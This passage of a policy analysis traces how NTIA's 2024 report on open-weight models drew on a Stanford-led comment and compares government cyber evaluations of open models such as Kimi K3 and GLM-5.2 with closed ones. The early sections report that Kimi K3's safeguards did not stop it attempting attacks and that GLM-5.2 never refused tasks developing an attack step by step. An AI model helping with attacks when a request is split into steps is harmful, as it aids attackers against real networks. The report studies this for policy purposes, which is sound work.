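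The leading closed models were still far ahead. They reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The leading closed models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

Kimi K3, then, could do nothing that the best closed models couldn't. But the testers had switched off some safeguards that are on in the public versions of the closed models, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI found much the same with GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step.

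Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

These tests are limited because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and because they measure what a model can do, not what criminals have done with it. They also don't directly contradict the 2024 judgment on finding flaws, since the Chrome test starts from flaws that are already known. But that judgment is no longer a reliable guide to cyber risk in general. Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with bug finders and Llama 2, and an open model that can sometimes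 carry out a whole attack by itself is a new kind of tool.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, usually by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases.

AISI did this with its simulated networks and 70 short cybersecurity tasks, which ranged from tasks for people with little security knowledge to tasks for experts with ten years' experience. CAISI uses a broader set of tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, used an index of cyber capabilities. The newest general estimate is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3, 2026.

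| Open model | Measured by | Capabilities | Behind closed models by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
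| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka | General | 177 days |

The best open models therefore trail by roughly three to eight months, depending on the model and the test. It is harder to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026. Barry's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of the 2026 range, although his index isn't directly comparable with AISI's tests.

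Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. AISI saw some of its biggest jumps ever in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match them.

In assessing cybersecurity risk in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. Defenders still do, but their lead is only a few months if attackers are limited to open models. AISI describes this period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. That may be enough time for a company that installs updates within days, but far too little for one that runs old equipment it can't easily patch.

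A delay of a few months gives little protection against abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation says the AI-generated material it sees is already highly realistic and often indistinguishable from photographs, and offenders can keep using the open models they have.

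## What NTIA's report took from the comment

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* came out on July 30, 2024, four months after the deadline for comments. The agency found too little evidence either to conclude that the government should restrict open models' weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended against restrictions for now, while the government collects evidence, compares it with thresholds and prepares to act on the results.

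NTIA considered two other approaches: restricting weights immediately, and simply accepting or promoting openness. It worried that the hands-off approach would leave the government less able to understand new risks. It also admitted that monitoring would be expensive and that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do it well. NTIA (2024) was more enthusiastic in its press release, where it described its recommendations as "embracing openness".

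The signatories had also told NTIA that the evidence was too limited for a decisive recommendation. NTIA's agreement with them doesn't show that they influenced the agency, but the report's 286 endnotes help trace where its arguments came from.

### Where NTIA cites the signatories

NTIA cites the comment under its authors' names in three endnotes. In endnote 30, it quotes the comment's definition of marginal risk as one of many examples of commenters' support for a marginal risk test. In endnote 181, it quotes the comment's whole paragraph on competition, next to its own statement that the effect of open weights on upstream markets needs further study. In endnote 233, it quotes the comment's point that several kinds of safety and security research need model weights, to support its claim that restrictions might hamper research.

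NTIA cites the companion paper by Kapoor and colleagues much more often, in 14 endnotes, plus one in which it quotes another commenter who cites the paper. Seven of the 14 are about competition and research, two about cyberattacks, two about CSAM and NCII, one about disinformation, and two about the marginal-risk test. NTIA uses the paper to defend openness, but also quotes it on a drawback, that open developers lack the user feedback closed developers get.

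The clearest evidence of influence is endnote 90. For its chapter on harms to society, NTIA adopts the paper's definition of marginal risk word for word, as the added risk from intentional misuse "beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". The comment defines the term slightly differently, so this wording came from the paper.

NTIA's recommendations cite neither text, but they twice cite *AI safety is not a model property*, a blog post that two of the signatories, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published six days before the comment. NTIA uses the post to support the idea that some risks call for measures other than restrictions on weights. It adds that the most effective measures will often be "downstream of the model weights", almost the same phrase as in the comment. The signatories' argument about downstream interventions therefore reached the recommendations,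 but NTIA credits the post rather than the comment.

### A quotation under another group's name

Endnote 30 begins with a passage identical to paragraph 2 of the comment, in Stanford HAI's copy. The passage is a request that NTIA put marginal risk in the foreground and direct agencies to assess it. NTIA attributes it to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, 23 people from different sectors who also wrote in their personal capacities.

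They do not appear in the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), which has the same date as the comment. The group probably did not file a different version with NTIA, because in two other endnotes NTIA quotes the group accurately and gives page numbers that match the posted copy.

NTIA probably made a clerical error. It gives page 2 as the source of the passage, and on page 2 of its submission the working group discusses marginal risk, citing the companion paper for the definition. The quoted paragraph is on page 1 of the comment. It looks as if someone at NTIA noted the right page of the working group's submission but pasted in text from the comment. Rishi Bommasani, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed both documents, but that doesn't explain the error, because the quoted words appear in only one of them.

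If this is right, NTIA quoted the comment four times but credited its authors only three times. The mistake also hides a disagreement, because the working group proposed safeguards that the signatories did not. The working group wanted a "policy bias" toward openness, but it also asked for "precautionary friction", meaning small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release. It recommended pilot programs for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, and for structured access, in which the developer controls who can use a model and how.

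### Many commenters with the same request

NTIA would very probably have used some version of the marginal-risk test without the Stanford-led comment. It received 332 comments, and in endnote 30 it quotes 17 of them on marginal risk, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the US Chamber of Commerce. Before anyone commented, NTIA had also asked for comparisons with closed models and other technologies.

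The 17 comments are not all independent, however. The companion paper had co-authors from Meta and GitHub, and both companies are on the list. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also on the list, names Kapoor and colleagues when it recommends the test. Outside the list, SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, cited work by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues in its submission. The comment was therefore only one of several routes by which the signatories' research reached NTIA. I would credit that research with much of the vocabulary in NTIA's report, but I can attribute very little to the comment alone.

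NTIA recommended monitoring but, for the present, no restrictions, and this conclusion had several possible sources too. GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) also opposed restrictions and asked for an evidence-based approach. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, but also recommended better monitoring and forecasting.

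The closest match to NTIA's position, that the government should wait while getting ready to act, comes from Johns Hopkins. In a passage that NTIA quotes in endnote 216, the center asked the government to prepare export controls on open models for use if they became relevant, but not to impose them right away. The signatories never discussed preparing restrictions.

### A stricter version of the test

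The signatories left open whether to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technologies. NTIA's test requires both comparisons. A risk is marginal only if it exceeds both the risk from closed dual-use models and the risk from search engines, other technologies and smaller AI models. NTIA also requires that the risk go beyond what previously released open weights make possible, a condition missing from the comment.

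In the invented fraud example, the new open model allowed 65 frauds. The signatories' definition gives an added risk of 25 or 15 frauds, depending on the baseline, and NTIA's gives 15. If an earlier open model already allowed 60 frauds, only 5 would count.

The extra condition makes sense because restricting a new model can only prevent the risk that model would add. NTIA says the condition matters most for policies that restrict weights. But it also sets a moving baseline, so total risk can grow through a series of small increases.

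NTIA seems to have seen the danger. It warns that the test does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because "other equally unsafe systems already exist". The signatories should have made this important qualification themselves. Still, NTIA doesn't explain what an agency should do when a new model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from existing ones.

NTIA treats risks and benefits more evenly than the signatories did. They demanded substantial evidence only for risks, while NTIA also asks what benefits open weights add beyond those of closed models and other technologies. It wants the government to consider intervening when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit. Kapoor and colleagues' framework had no way to weigh the two. NTIA supplies a rule but doesn't explain how to apply it, and concludes that models were changing too fast to tell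 whether the risks or the benefits were greater overall.

### Agreement on abuse imagery, caution elsewhere

NTIA and the signatories agree most clearly about CSAM and NCII. NTIA finds that open models increase the marginal risk of both, compared with closed models and with older technologies. It cites the companion paper on NCII and relies on some of the same research as the signatories on CSAM, including the report by Thiel and colleagues.

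Most of the models that people have used to make CSAM are too small to count as dual-use models. NTIA puts the cutoff at 10 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models used, has 860 million. NTIA knew of no open image generator above the cutoff. Restricting dual-use models would miss the models behind the best-documented harm, which NTIA lists as an argument against such a restriction.

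Under NTIA's own test, a risk is not marginal if smaller models pose it equally, so the test should also exclude abuse imagery. NTIA discusses this harm anyway, as a guide to what larger models might do. That is sensible, but the strongest evidence in the report therefore had little bearing on the question the president had asked.

NTIA is more cautious about cyberattacks than the signatories, who had judged the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection to be low. It calls the marginal cyber risk unclear and suggests that, in the near term, open models may help attackers most with phishing and other deception. It draws on the companion paper for two reasons to doubt a large effect: attackers can already get hacking tools free online, and they may not want to spend time and money adapting their methods to open models.

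NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or other weapons than the internet did. It expected this could change with models trained on specialized or confidential data. It also discussed biological design tools, models that work with DNA or proteins and may be dangerous at sizes well below the order's threshold. The signatories mentioned biosecurity only as one of the areas they had reviewed.

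Another part of NTIA's report, which has almost no counterpart in the comment, considers whether rival governments could use American open models for military and intelligence work, and whether free access to the weights would undermine US controls on chip exports. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading model might still be able to run one that an American company has given away.

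### Thresholds and warning time

NTIA went further than the signatories, who never described what evidence would justify a restriction. It proposed that the government keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. The indicators can be technical, such as a model's abilities, or social, such as how widely people use it.

NTIA's scheme resembles the working group's advice more than anything in the comment. The group had told NTIA to distinguish what a threshold is meant to capture, how to measure it, the value that triggers action, and the action itself. It had also warned against relying on computing power alone. NTIA doesn't cite the group as a source for the scheme, so the resemblance is suggestive at most.

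An appendix shows how the scheme might work for the risk that a model helps someone create a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much expertise a person needs when using the model, and how easily they could get the materials. The possible responses are to restrict open weights and access to closed models, restrict materials, or add security controls to the fine-tuning of closed models.

| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
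|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

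NTIA presents the table as an illustration of the process and doesn't propose these particular thresholds. The table is still the most useful part of the report for anyone worried about a moving baseline, because its categories stay the same however many models developers have already released. If successive models bring a weapon within reach of people with a master's degree, then a bachelor's degree, then no special training, the table shows the change even if each model adds only a little.

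NTIA also addressed the problem that evidence about an open model may come too late. Closed models usually reach a new capability first, so tests of the best closed models can show what open ones will soon be able to do. NTIA calls this lag the "policymaking runway" and wants the government to keep measuring it. It also recommends auditing leading closed models, and making the audits compulsory where appropriate and legally allowed. The signatories had only asked policymakers to consider disclosure requirements.

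The signatories did not answer NTIA's question about this interval, so the agency relied on others. It quotes estimates of about a year and a half from the Center for AI Policy and six months to a year from the company Unlearn.AI. Stability AI, which develops open models, gave examples of eight and ten months. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate.

### After the executive order

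NTIA could only advise, and the president who had asked for its advice left office less than six months after its report. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is friendlier to open models than NTIA had been. Under the plan, the government is to encourage open models, developers decide whether to release weights, and NTIA is to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan has no counterpart to NTIA's thresholds for restricting weights.

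The marginal-risk test also came up in the debate over technical guidance. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, published draft guidelines on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. Stanford scholars responded in September, asking for stronger guidance on reproducible and third-party evaluations and for open releases to continue unless there was evidence of marginal risk. The institute's second draft, in January 2025, gave marginal risk more emphasis. Others had also commented on the first draft, so the timing alone doesn't show whose advice the institute took.

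Congress chose a downstream intervention for nonconsensual intimate imagery. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. This closely fits the signatories' advice, but Congress could have had the idea without the comment, because US copyright law has had a notice-and-takedown system since 1998.

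The work that most closely resembles NTIA's monitoring proposals is that of CAISI, the name of the AI Safety Institute since June 2025. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 measured how many months the model trailed closed ones, a gap NTIA wanted the government to track. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights, and NTIA had recommended this kind of testing for some open models. Again, the similarity doesn't prove that NTIA's report influenced CAISI, because the Action Plan separately directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models.

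In 2024, NTIA could still write that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. But it warned that the risks would persist if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them too. A US ban on releasing weights would not have applied to the Chinese companies that developed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.
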